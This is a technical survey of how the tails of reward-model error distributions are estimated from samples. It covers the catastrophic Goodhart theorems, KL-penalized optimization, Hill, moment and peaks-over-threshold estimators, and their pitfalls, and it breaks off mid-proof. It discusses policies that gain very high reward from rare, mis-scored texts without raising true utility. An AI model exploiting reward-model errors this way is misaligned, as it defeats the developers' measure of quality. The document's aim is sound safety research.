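# Estimating the tail behavior of reward model errors from finite samples

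## Reward model errors and why their tail matters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts how much a person would approve of the answer or whether it is correct. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judges because training takes far more judgments than people can supply. They may train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or, without further training, they may sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. Both methods favour answers with unusually high scores. Some of those answers are good, and others score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The balance between the two depends heavily on how often very large errors occur, that is, on the tail of the error distribution.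 Theorems about optimizing such scores have opposite conclusions for different tails, so researchers have tried to estimate from samples which kind of tail real reward models have.

### Scores and errors

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then fits the network to those picks with the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

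1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B))),

where U_A and U_B are the two scores. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the person picked, averaged over all pairs. (Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a book-length introduction to these methods.)

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, but the unit has a fixed meaning. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1. A few labels per pair cannot distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20, so very high scores are largely extrapolation. The usual reward model is a language model with a single-output linear layer on top, and Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that this design makes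 the reward unbounded.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose notation is the standard one here, write the reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true utility of the text and X is the error. This is a definition, not an assumption, because X is simply U − V. It does require V to be on the same scale as U. The error is also not noise in the everyday sense: a fixed reward model usually makes the same error each time it scores the same text. X is random only because the text is. The text comes from the base policy, the language model as it was before anyone optimized it against the reward ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that produces outputs). So the distribution of X belongs to a reward model and a base policy together, and a different base policy can give the same reward model a different tail.

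### Heavy and light tails

The tail function F̄(x) is the probability that a quantity exceeds x. Kwa and his coauthors use the standard definition of a heavy tail: for every s > 0,

e^(sx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

In words, the tail function falls more slowly than every exponential, however slow that exponential is. A light tail stays below some decaying exponential.

The normal distribution has a light tail, which falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). The exponential distribution, with tail e^(−x), is also light, but it is the borderline case. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal, has a heavy tail, and so does the Pareto distribution, whose tail is a power law x^(−α). Whether a tail is heavy doesn't depend on the distribution's spread, so a lognormal with hardly any spread still has a heavier tail than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000.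 The next section explains the tail index, which summarizes the shape of the tail in one number.

### What it costs to make a rare event common

Developers who train against a reward usually try to keep the model close to the base policy, where they expect the reward model to be more accurate. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For an optimized distribution P and a base distribution Q it is

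KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)),

summed over all texts y, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training then maximizes the average of U minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-N also has a KL divergence from the base policy, which Mroueh shows is at most log N − (N − 1)/N under mild conditions. For N = 64 that is about 3.2 nats.

Now take some event with probability q under the base policy, such as "the reward exceeds 100", and raise its probability to a. The cheapest way is to scale up every text inside the event by the factor a/q and scale down every text outside it by (1 − a)/(1 − q). The KL divergence is then

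a·log(a/q) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

When a is small and q is much smaller, the second term is close to −a and the first term dominates, so the required KL divergence is about a·log(a/q). For making a one-in-a-million event happen 1% of the time, this formula gives about 0.09 nats, and the exact expression gives about 0.08. Rarity enters only through a logarithm, which is multiplied by the small probability a, so a policy can occasionally produce very unusual text with almost no increase in KL divergence.

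Whether this is dangerous depends on how much reward the rare text brings. Let the event be "the reward exceeds t", so that q = F̄(t), and set a = c/t for some constant c. A share c/t of the answers now has a reward above t, which raises the average reward by about c or more. The cost is at most

(c/t)·log(1/F̄(t)).

A tail is heavy exactly when log(1/F̄(t)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, which makes the required KL divergence go to zero as t grows. The table gives the approximate KL divergence, a·log(a/q) in nats, needed to raise the average reward by one unit or slightly more (c = 1).

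| Reward distribution under the base policy | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.46 | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Lognormal (standard) | 0.22 | 0.085 | 0.020 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Normal (standard) | 5.1 | 50 | 500 |

With the two heavy tails, raising the average reward by one unit takes less KL divergence as the text becomes more extreme. With a normal tail it takes more, and with an exponential tail it takes about one nat however extreme the text is.

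The core of Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues is that, for any heavy-tailed Q with a finite mean, there are distributions P with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from Q. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. A procedure draws n values whose tail is exp(−x^θ), with θ between 0 and 1. It keeps the largest with probability c/log n and otherwise keeps one at random. As n grows, a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded, but the expected value of the choice grows without limit, at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1).

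Theorem 2 is the opposite result for light tails. If the KL divergence is bounded then so is the mean, and as the divergence goes to zero the mean returns to its base value. A short way to see this is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for every s > 0:

E_P[U] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(sU)]) / s.

The KL divergence limits the average reward when the tail is light, because the average of e^(sU) is then finite for small enough s > 0. A heavy tail makes that average infinite for every s > 0, so the inequality gives no bound. Mroueh shows that for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average reward can rise by at most √(2σ²·KL), where σ² is the variance bound. With σ = 1, the gain is at most 0.2 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and at most 10 at 50 nats.

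Theorem 3 extends the failure from distributions of numbers to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore multiply the probability of each finished text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then find token-by-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. The KL divergence between the new model and the original equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

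If V has a light tail, Theorems 2 and 3 together imply what the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Policies exist with very high average reward, almost no KL divergence, and utility no better than the base policy's. Nearly all of their answers are ordinary, but a tiny fraction have extremely high scores. The theorems prove only that such policies exist. Kwa and his coauthors do not think training must end up at one, and consider it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together, which could allow V to rise too.

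### Which tail each result needs

The failure result concerns the tail of U under the base policy and needs no assumption about how error and utility relate. Anyone with the base policy and the reward model can sample U by repeatedly generating text and scoring it. However, if U is heavy-tailed because V is, the high rewards may reflect real utility, so a heavy tail in U is not necessarily a problem.

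The guarantee, Theorem 4, has stricter conditions. X and V must both be light-tailed and independent of each other, and V must have no upper limit. Under those conditions, the average utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty weight β goes to zero. This result depends mainly on independence. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each text by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If X is independent of V, the error factor e^(X/β) has the same average at every level of utility, so the distribution of V shifts upward exactly as it would without error.

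That constant has to be finite, but for exponential error the average of e^(X/β) is infinite once β is small enough, and then no optimal policy exists. The guarantee therefore needs a slightly stronger condition than "light-tailed" in the formal sense. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) find the same boundary for best-of-N, assuming bounded utility and independent error. As N grows, average utility approaches the best attainable value under normal error, levels off somewhere above the base average under Laplace error (a two-sided exponential), and eventually returns to the base average under heavy-tailed error. The idea that the outcome depends on the error's tail goes back to an earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which modeled optimization as selection for high values of a goal plus an independent error.

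Light-tailed error guarantees very little unless the error is independent of true utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true utility V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Nearly all very high rewards then come from that middle band, so selecting for them cannot raise average utility above 1. The paper gives the limit as 0 when it should be 1, the top of the band, but the counterexample still works. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N can do worse than random choice even when the error is normal, if the error varies most among poor answers. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and they suspect dependence is why optimization can lower true utility even where rewards look light-tailed.

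There is also a practical obstacle. Nobody can sample X without knowing V, which takes a trusted human judgment or a checkable answer for every text. So most measurements look at U and infer something about X. The inference is reasonable but has a gap. For X to exceed x, either U must exceed x/2 or V must lie below −x/2, so

Pr(X > x) ≤ Pr(U > x/2) + Pr(V < −x/2).

A light upper tail in U therefore gives a light upper tail in X only if V has a light lower tail, meaning that disastrous answers are exponentially rare. A reward model that gives ordinary scores to occasional catastrophic answers would have a heavy-tailed error even though its scores are light-tailed. Kwa and his coauthors acknowledge that U can be light-tailed when X and V are both heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual.

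### No real reward is literally heavy-tailed

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the maximum length of text it can process), so there are finitely many possible texts. One of them has the highest reward, and the tail function is exactly zero above that reward. Strictly speaking, every reward model is therefore light-tailed, and the failure theorem never applies.

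This offers limited reassurance, because the number of texts is astronomical (Kwa and his coauthors put it above 10^2000 for their experiments) and the highest reward could be very large. They call a reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. In the cost formula, the relevant condition is that log(1/F̄(t))/t becomes small before t reaches the highest reward.

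How far into the tail one has to look depends on the optimizer. Best-of-64 mostly selects from the top few percent of answers. Training with a KL penalty has no such limit. A policy allowed 10 nats of KL divergence from the base model could produce, in 1% of its answers, text whose base probability is around 10^−436. Training might never find such text, but the penalty would not rule it out.

### Three choices in every measurement

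Measuring "the tail of a reward model" requires first choosing between U and X. U is easy to sample, and its tail bears directly on the failure result. The guarantee depends on the tail of X, which requires labels to measure.

The sampling distribution matters just as much, because the theorems concern text from the base policy. Researchers have also scored random strings of tokens, which a sensible base policy would not write. Pooling scores across prompts can produce a heavy tail even when the scores for each prompt have none. If rewards are normal within each prompt but their variance differs between prompts, the pooled scores can follow a Student t-distribution, which has a power-law tail.

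Tail behavior also depends on the scale of the reward. Exponentiating a normally distributed reward gives a lognormal one, so a light tail becomes heavy while the ranking of answers stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that a toxicity classifier's scores looked heavy-tailed as probabilities and light-tailed after conversion to log-odds. Such a change of scale does not affect best-of-N, which, as Gui and colleagues note, uses only the ranks of the scores. It does affect KL-penalized training, because the factor e^(U/β) changes with the scale, so the relevant tail there is that of the score as it enters the training objective.

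## How tail shape is estimated: the Hill estimator, threshold fits and tests

After a researcher chooses a quantity, a sampling distribution and a scale, the data are a list of numbers, such as 30,000 rewards. Z denotes the sampled quantity, which may be the reward U or, where labels exist, the error X. The sample describes the middle of the distribution well, but the theorems depend on values larger than almost all of those sampled. Hydrologists and insurers extrapolate to such values with a branch of statistics called extreme value theory. It works because tails can take only a few shapes in the limit, and these can be distinguished by one number, the tail index ξ.

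### Limit laws for maxima and exceedances

Best-of-N keeps the largest of N rewards, and the classical theory starts from the same operation. Take the maximum of N independent draws of Z, subtract a constant and divide by another, where both constants may depend on N. If the result converges to any distribution other than a single point, then that distribution must be, up to a change of origin and unit,

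G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), wherever 1 + ξx > 0.

At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). Beirlant, Caeiro and Gomes (2012), in *An Overview and Open Research Topics in Statistics of Univariate Extremes*, trace the result to papers published between 1927 and 1943 by Fréchet, Fisher and Tippett, von Mises and Gnedenko. The sign of ξ separates three classes of distribution.

| Class | Tail index | Members | Largest of N draws |
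|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | ξ > 0 | Pareto, Student t | grows like N^ξ |
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | exponential, gamma, normal | grows like log N (exponential) or √(2 log N) (normal) |
| Weibull | ξ < 0 | uniform, beta | approaches a finite upper limit |

Two of the limits follow from short calculations. For exponential data, the probability that the maximum of N independent samples stays below x + log N is (1 − e^(−x)/N)^N, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)). For a Pareto distribution with tail z^(−α), the probability that the maximum stays below x·N^(1/α) is (1 − x^(−α)/N)^N, which tends to exp(−x^(−α)), the Fréchet case with ξ = 1/α.

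The Gumbel class (ξ = 0) includes some distributions with a finite upper limit and some heavy-tailed ones, such as the lognormal, so ξ = 0 does not mean "light-tailed". The next section deals with this problem.

Maxima use the data wastefully, because a block of 100 draws contributes only one number. Most modern work uses every observation above a high threshold t. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, gave a method for this that applies to all common continuous distributions. The theory behind it, which Balkema and de Haan had also worked out in 1974, is that the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

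Pr(Z − t > y | Z > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0.

At ξ = 0 the right-hand side is e^(−y/σ). The index ξ is the same as in the law for maxima, and the scale σ depends on the threshold. If ξ is negative, the excess cannot be larger than −σ/ξ.

The formula is exact for some distributions, including the exponential, whose excesses over any threshold are also exponential. It is also exact for Pareto data, which satisfy Pr(Z > t + y | Z > t) = (1 + y/t)^(−α), the formula with ξ = 1/α and σ = t/α. For normal data it is only approximate, and the approximation improves very slowly as t rises. Coles's *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (2001) is a standard textbook on fitting these models.

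### The Hill estimator

If one is willing to assume a power law, ξ is easy to estimate. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, assumed a form only for the tail and none for the rest of the distribution. Suppose that F̄(z) = C·z^(−α) above some positive threshold t. Then for any y ≥ 1,

Pr(Z/t > y | Z > t) = y^(−α).

Now take logarithms. If W = log(Z/t), then Pr(W > w) = e^(−αw), so W has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α = ξ. To estimate ξ, we average W over the observations above the threshold. In practice the threshold is itself an observation. Sort the data from largest to smallest as Z₍₁₎ ≥ Z₍₂₎ ≥ …, use the (k+1)th value as the threshold, and compute

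ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(Z₍ᵢ₎ / Z₍ₖ₊₁₎), summing over i = 1, …, k.

The Hill estimate is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. The log-likelihood of k exponential values Wᵢ with rate α is k·log α − α·ΣWᵢ, which peaks at α = k/ΣWᵢ, so the estimate of ξ = 1/α is the average of the Wᵢ. An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so this average has a standard error of ξ/√k. For a Pareto tail with α = 5 and k = 300, the estimate of ξ should be 0.20 with a standard error of 0.012.

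The Hill estimator is also biased when the tail is not an exact power law, and real tails rarely are. Belzile and Davison (2026) give the general result in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. For large samples, √k·(ξ̂ − ξ) is approximately normal with mean λ/(1 − ρ) and variance ξ², where ρ ≤ 0 describes how fast the tail approaches its power law, and λ depends on the distribution and on how k grows with the sample size. In practice λ is unknown, and the standard error ξ/√k does not account for it.

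### Choosing k

A small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large k includes observations from the middle of the distribution, which don't reflect the tail. The theory requires k to grow with the sample size n while k/n shrinks to zero. Using a fixed fraction, such as the top 1%, therefore fails in the limit, although people often do it.

To choose k, analysts usually draw a Hill plot, a graph of ξ̂ against k, and look for a flat stretch. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, show that this works well for data that are Pareto or nearly so. For 5,000 draws from a stable distribution with ξ = 5, they consider it practically impossible to read the true value off the plot. They suggest putting k on a logarithmic axis, which gives more room to the small values of k, where the bias is low. The ordinary plot is better for exact Pareto data, but an analyst never knows whether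 the data are exactly Pareto, so they recommend drawing both. The curve can also look flat by chance, because neighboring estimates share nearly all their data and so the curve behaves like a random walk.

Many automatic rules try to minimize variance plus squared bias, which requires an estimate of ρ. Experts disagree about how well ρ can be estimated for this purpose. Beirlant and his coauthors describe corrected estimators that remove the leading bias and keep the Hill estimator's variance, but this requires estimating the extra parameters from a much larger share of the data. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures and consider estimates of ρ far too noisy to be useful, so they prefer to fix ρ at a negative value.

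In Belzile and Davison's main example, 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, the Hill estimate ranged from 0.20 to 0.51 depending on the rule for choosing k. Those values correspond to tail exponents from 5 down to 2. Generalized Pareto fits to the same data gave estimates between 0.07 and 0.24. They doubt that a "correct" threshold exists, since most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail.

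### What the Hill estimator does to light tails

Each term of the Hill estimate is the logarithm of a ratio of at least 1, so the estimate is never negative, and it is positive for practically any data. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) shows this on simulated lognormal samples, whose true index is zero. The standard error equals the estimate divided by √k, so the estimate is always √k standard errors above zero. With k = 300, that is about 17 standard errors, whether the data are Pareto, normal or uniform. Hill plots can therefore measure a power law only if there is one, which is why *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) warns against using them to establish that a tail is heavy.

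For 30,000 independent samples, the Hill estimate would fall around the values in the table. For the exponential distribution with k = 300, the threshold is log 100 ≈ 4.61 and the excess E over it is again exponential, so the entry is the average of log(1 + E/4.61), or 0.183.

| Data | True ξ | k = 3,000 (top 10%) | k = 300 (top 1%) | k = 30 (top 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.183 | 0.128 |
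| Standard normal | 0 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.083 |
| Pareto, α = 5 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Exponential plus 5 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.095 | 0.078 |
| Pareto, α = 5, plus 5 | 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.099 |

At k = 300 the estimates for the exponential and the Pareto differ by 0.017, about one and a half standard errors, which is too little to tell a light tail from a power law with α = 5. The trend along the row is more informative, because the exponential estimate falls as k shrinks and the Pareto estimate does not. But at k = 30 the standard error for the Pareto is 0.037, so the gap is still only about two standard errors.

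For exponential data, the estimate is roughly 1/(1 + log(n/k)), so more data brings it toward zero very slowly. With k held at 300, halving the estimate from 0.183 takes about 6.7 million samples, and getting it below 0.05 takes more than 50 billion.

### The arbitrary zero point

The last two rows of the table show a different problem, which is that shifting the data changes the Hill estimate. Rácz and Kertész (2009), in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, note that the estimate stays the same when we multiply all the data by a constant but changes when we add a constant. Adding 5 to exponential data roughly halves the estimate at k = 300, from 0.183 to 0.095. Adding 5 to the Pareto data lowers it from 0.200 to 0.076, which is below the estimate for the unshifted normal data, so a shift can make a power law look lighter-tailed than a normal distribution. Subtracting a constant raises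 the estimate, and exponential data recentered to have mean zero give about 0.225, more than the unshifted Pareto data.

The Hill estimate changes when a constant is added to the data, which is a serious problem for rewards because their zero point is arbitrary. Each training comparison involves a single prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change the loss. The level of the scores depends on how the network was initialized, how it generalizes, and whether someone normalized its output afterwards. Two reward models that fit the human comparisons equally well, and rank every pair of answers to a prompt identically, could therefore have quite different Hill estimates. If the threshold is negative, the usual formula does not make sense.

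To account for an unknown shift s, Aban and Meerschaert fit a Pareto tail of the form Pr(Z > z) = C·(z − s)^(−α), and Rácz and Kertész choose the shift and the threshold together. A simpler solution is to use the excesses Z − t, which do not change when the same constant is added to every value and to the threshold t. None of these methods removes constants that differ between prompts, so those constants remain in the data when scores are pooled across prompts.

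### Peaks over threshold

Peaks over threshold is the standard method for excesses. It assumes nothing about the sign of ξ. The analyst picks a threshold t, keeps the k observations above it, and computes the excesses yᵢ = Zᵢ − t. The next step is to find the ξ and σ that maximize the generalized Pareto log-likelihood,

−k·log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

The solution has a form that makes the comparison with Hill easy. If θ = ξ/σ, then at the maximum

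ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(1 + θ̂yᵢ).

The Hill estimate is the same expression with θ fixed at 1/t, since log(Z/t) = log(1 + y/t). Fixing θ this way makes the estimate always positive and dependent on where zero is placed. Peaks over threshold avoids both problems by estimating θ from the data, but its estimate is less precise.

Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, worked out the large-sample behavior of such fits for all three limit classes. If ξ > −1/2, the variance of ξ̂ is approximately

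(1 + ξ)² / k,

compared with ξ²/k for the Hill estimator. At ξ = 0.2 the standard error is six times as large, so it takes 36 times as many exceedances to reach the same precision. The Hill estimator's apparent accuracy comes from assuming a power law with its origin at zero, which is just what is in doubt for a reward model.

With 30,000 samples and a threshold at the top 1%, k = 300 and the standard error near ξ = 0 is 1/√300 ≈ 0.058, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.11. An exponential tail has ξ = 0, but an estimate of exactly zero would also be compatible with any ξ up to 0.11, which includes every power law with an exponent α of about 9 or more. Since the standard error grows with ξ, a more careful calculation puts the limit at 0.13, or α of about 8. Such tails fall off steeply but are still heavy, so the failure theorem of Kwa and colleagues would apply to them. Excluding α =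 20 would require an interval of ±0.05, which takes about 1,500 exceedances, or 150,000 samples at the same threshold.

These intervals also assume that the generalized Pareto law holds exactly above t. Belzile and Davison fitted it to ten million exceedances from a normal distribution, far more than anyone would have in practice. They got ξ̂ = −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088 above the 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles, although the true limit is zero. The fitted quantiles still followed the true ones well for tail probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, so the error was harmless for extrapolation over that range. But because normal data produce modestly negative estimates, such an estimate is not by itself evidence of an upper limit.

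### Checking the fit and the threshold

After fitting, an analyst should ask whether the excesses look generalized Pareto at all. One can plot the sorted excesses against the quantiles of the fitted distribution, where a good fit gives a straight line. Formal versions measure the distance between the fitted distribution function Ĝ and the data. Neves and Fraga Alves (2008), in *Testing Extreme Value Conditions*, describe two statistics that Choulakian and Stephens adapted to this problem. With the excesses sorted from smallest to largest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is

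W² = Σ (Ĝ(y₍ᵢ₎) − (2i − 1)/(2k))² + 1/(12k).

The Anderson–Darling statistic is similar but gives more weight to the two ends of the distribution. Because the parameters are estimated from the same data, the usual critical values are wrong, so the analyst needs special tables or a simulation.

Belzile and Davison note that the standard critical values for these tests hold only for unrounded data. This could matter for reward models that run in 16-bit arithmetic. In the common bfloat16 format, numbers between 4 and 8 are spaced 1/32 apart, so many high scores would be exactly equal.

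The other check is to raise the threshold. If the excesses over t follow a generalized Pareto law with parameters ξ and σ, then the excesses over any higher threshold v follow one with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − t), so the estimate of ξ should stay roughly constant as the threshold rises. One can also plot the average excess over v against v, which for ξ < 1 should give a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). For exponential data the average excess is 1 at every threshold. Between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles it falls from 0.34 to 0.28 for the normal and rises from 0.63 to 1.00 for the Pareto with α = 5.

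Zhou requires the estimate of ξ to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points. For 30,000 samples and a threshold at the 97% quantile, this means comparing the estimate from 900 exceedances with those from 1,500 and 300. The sets are nested, so the variance of the difference between two estimates is roughly the difference of their variances. Near ξ = 0, the change in the estimate between 900 and 300 exceedances therefore has a standard deviation of √(1/300 − 1/900) ≈ 0.047. About three in ten samples from an exact generalized Pareto distribution would fail the rule by chance. This makes the rule a reasonable guard against false claims, but failing it does not show that the generalized Pareto model is wrong.

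The opposite mistake is to accept a threshold because the confidence intervals overlap. Belzile and Davison found that automated versions of this check often choose the lowest candidate threshold, because the intervals are wide enough to overlap even when there is real drift in the estimates.

### The moment estimator

Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan proposed a compromise in 1989 that keeps the logarithms but allows negative values. Let M₁ be the Hill estimate and M₂ the average of the squared log-ratios. The moment estimator is

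ξ̂ = M₁ + ½ · (1 − 1/(M₂/M₁² − 1)).

For an exact power law, the log-ratios are exponentially distributed, so M₂ = 2M₁² and the second term is zero, leaving the Hill estimate. For lighter tails, the log-ratios vary less, so M₂/M₁² falls below 2 and the second term is negative. The next table compares the methods at the top 1%, again leaving out sampling error.

| Data | True ξ | Hill | Moment | Generalized Pareto fit |
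|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Exponential plus 5 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Standard normal | 0 | 0.13 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Pareto, α = 5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pareto, α = 5, plus 5 | 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The moment estimator corrects nearly all of the Hill estimator's error on the exponential, and the shift hardly affects it in these examples. It still needs a positive threshold. Its standard error is √(1 + ξ²)/√k when ξ is positive or zero. With k = 300 and ξ near zero, that is about 0.06, roughly the same as for the generalized Pareto fit. If the two estimates differ by much more than that, something is probably wrong with the threshold or the zero point.

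### Quantile plots

A plot can show problems that don't show up in a single number. A quantile plot shows each sorted data value against the value expected at its rank under a reference distribution. A straight line means the data follow the reference distribution up to a shift and a change of scale, so the location of zero doesn't affect whether the plot is straight.

A normal quantile plot shows the ith largest of n observations against the normal quantile at 1 − i/(n + 1). If the right-hand end bends upward, the upper tail is heavier than a normal tail. This is only weak evidence of a heavy tail, because data from the light-tailed exponential distribution also bend upward. The exponential distribution is a better reference for detecting heavy tails. An exponential quantile plot uses −log(i/(n + 1)) as the horizontal coordinate, so exponential data give a straight line, normal data bend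 down and Pareto data bend up. A log-survival plot shows the same information with the axes swapped and the sign of one axis reversed, so a heavy tail makes the curve flatten rather than steepen as it does in the quantile plot.

If we take the logarithm of the data first, a power law becomes a straight line with slope 1/α = ξ. Beirlant and colleagues point out that the Hill estimator is a simple way to estimate this slope from the k largest data points. But taking the logarithm brings back the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to the data bends the line.

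The last few points on the plot are the most noticeable and the least reliable. In a sample of 30,000 from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the largest value averages about 10.9 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that standard deviation. The top point can easily lie a full unit off the line by chance. Neighboring points are also correlated, so a run of five or ten points above the line is weaker evidence than five or ten independent deviations would be. It is sensible to simulate many samples from the fitted distribution and draw the band in which their points fall.

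### Testing ξ = 0 against ξ > 0

The simplest formal test divides the generalized Pareto estimate by its standard error. With k = 300 and a one-sided 5% level, the test rejects ξ = 0 when ξ̂ exceeds about 0.095. By the large-sample formula, it would detect a power law with α = 5 about 93% of the time, α = 10 about 53%, and α = 20 about 23%. Failing to reject ξ = 0 is therefore only weak evidence against a power law with α = 10 or higher.

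Other tests avoid fitting a model. Neves and Fraga Alves describe one, which they derive from a statistic by Greenwood, that compares the average squared excess with the square of the average excess:

G = mean(y²) / (mean(y))².

One test for a heavy tail uses G, the mean squared excess over a threshold divided by the square of the mean excess. For exponential excesses (ξ = 0), the population value of this ratio is 2. For a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ < 1/2, it is 2(1 − ξ)/(1 − 2ξ), or about 2.67 at ξ = 0.2. Under ξ = 0 and some technical conditions, √(k/4)·(G − 2) is approximately standard normal, where k is the number of excesses. With k = 300, a one-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects when G exceeds about 2.19. In simulations, this test detected heavy tails well but rarely detected slightly negative ξ. A related statistic by Hasofer and Wang was the most powerful for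 tails with an upper limit.

A cruder test, based on the largest observation, divides its excess by the average excess and subtracts log k. If ξ = 0, the result approximately follows the Gumbel distribution exp(−e^(−x)). For k = 300, the largest excess should then be about 6 times the average, and the test rejects ξ = 0 in favor of a heavier tail when the ratio exceeds about 8.7. Under a Pareto tail with α = 5, the typical ratio is about 9.5, and the test would detect the heavier tail only about 60% of the time. Neves and Fraga Alves still recommend it as a complement to the other tests because it seldom rejects by mistake.

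All these tests assume that some extreme value law describes the tail, and their own example shows how the tests can mislead when none does. They analyzed the lengths of 36,699 files from internet traffic, a sample of about the size used in the example above. All three tests firmly rejected ξ = 0, and the moment estimator stayed near ξ = 1 over a long range of k. Two further tests, which compare the whole observed tail with the best-fitting extreme value law, suggested that no such law fits, even though the earlier results pointed to a power law with α = 1.

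Tests run at many thresholds reuse the same observations, so their p-values depend on each other. If an analyst keeps trying thresholds until the result looks good, the standard corrections for multiple testing are therefore not guaranteed to work. It is safer to fix the threshold in advance or to report the estimates at every threshold.

### Several answers to one prompt

The standard errors above assume independent observations. Separate samples from the base policy meet this assumption when the analyst is studying a single prompt. Across a population of prompts, however, answers to the same prompt are not independent, because they share whatever makes that prompt score high or low, so the high scores come in clusters.

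Clustering makes the stated error too small, but the Hill estimator can still converge to the right value. Drees and colleagues list several kinds of dependent sequences for which it does, including moving averages and some Markov chains. None of these exactly matches the prompt-and-answer design, but the estimator should converge there too if the number of prompts keeps growing.

Suppose the 30,000 rewards come from 300 prompts with 100 answers each, and 30 of those prompts produce all 300 exceedances, ten each. If the ten exceedances from a prompt carried no more information than one, the effective sample size would be 30. The 95% interval around zero would widen from ±0.11 to ±0.36, and power laws with α as low as 2.8 would remain possible. In practice the loss of information is likely to be smaller. If the contributions of two exceedances from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3,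 the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The interval is then ±0.22, and power laws with α above about 4.6 remain possible.

Hydrologists face the same problem when one storm causes several days of flooding. They originally kept only the highest value in each cluster, hence the name "peaks over threshold". Doing this with rewards would mean keeping only the best answer to each prompt, which changes the distribution from single answers to best-of-100. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts with all their answers avoids this and gives more accurate confidence intervals, provided that enough different prompts contribute exceedances. For a fixed budget of 30,000 samples, it is therefore better to use many prompts with few answers each, unless the goal is to measure the tail for individual prompts.

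## Why a finite sample cannot rule out a heavy tail

Every estimator in the previous section assumes that the data above some threshold follow an extreme value law, so that the unseen part of the tail has the same shape as the part just above the threshold. We can check this assumption only over the range the sample covers. Without an assumption like this, no test can distinguish heavy tails from light ones, however large the sample. The proof below also shows how much harm the unseen part could do.

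### A rare heavy component

Let P be any light-tailed distribution of rewards, such as a normal distribution, and let H be any heavy-tailed one. For a small weight ε, form the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)·P + ε·H.

A draw from Q comes from H with probability ε and from P otherwise. The tail function of Q is therefore at least ε times the tail function of H. Since e^(sx)·H̄(x) grows without limit, it still does so when multiplied by ε. So Q is heavy-tailed for every ε above zero, even one in a trillion.

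Now suppose a researcher has n samples and a test for heavy tails with level a, which means that it reports a heavy tail with probability at most a when the data come from P. If the data come from Q instead, all n coin tosses pick P with probability (1 − ε)^n. The sample is then exactly a sample from P, and the test reports a heavy tail with probability at most a. For the remaining cases, assume that the test always succeeds. Then

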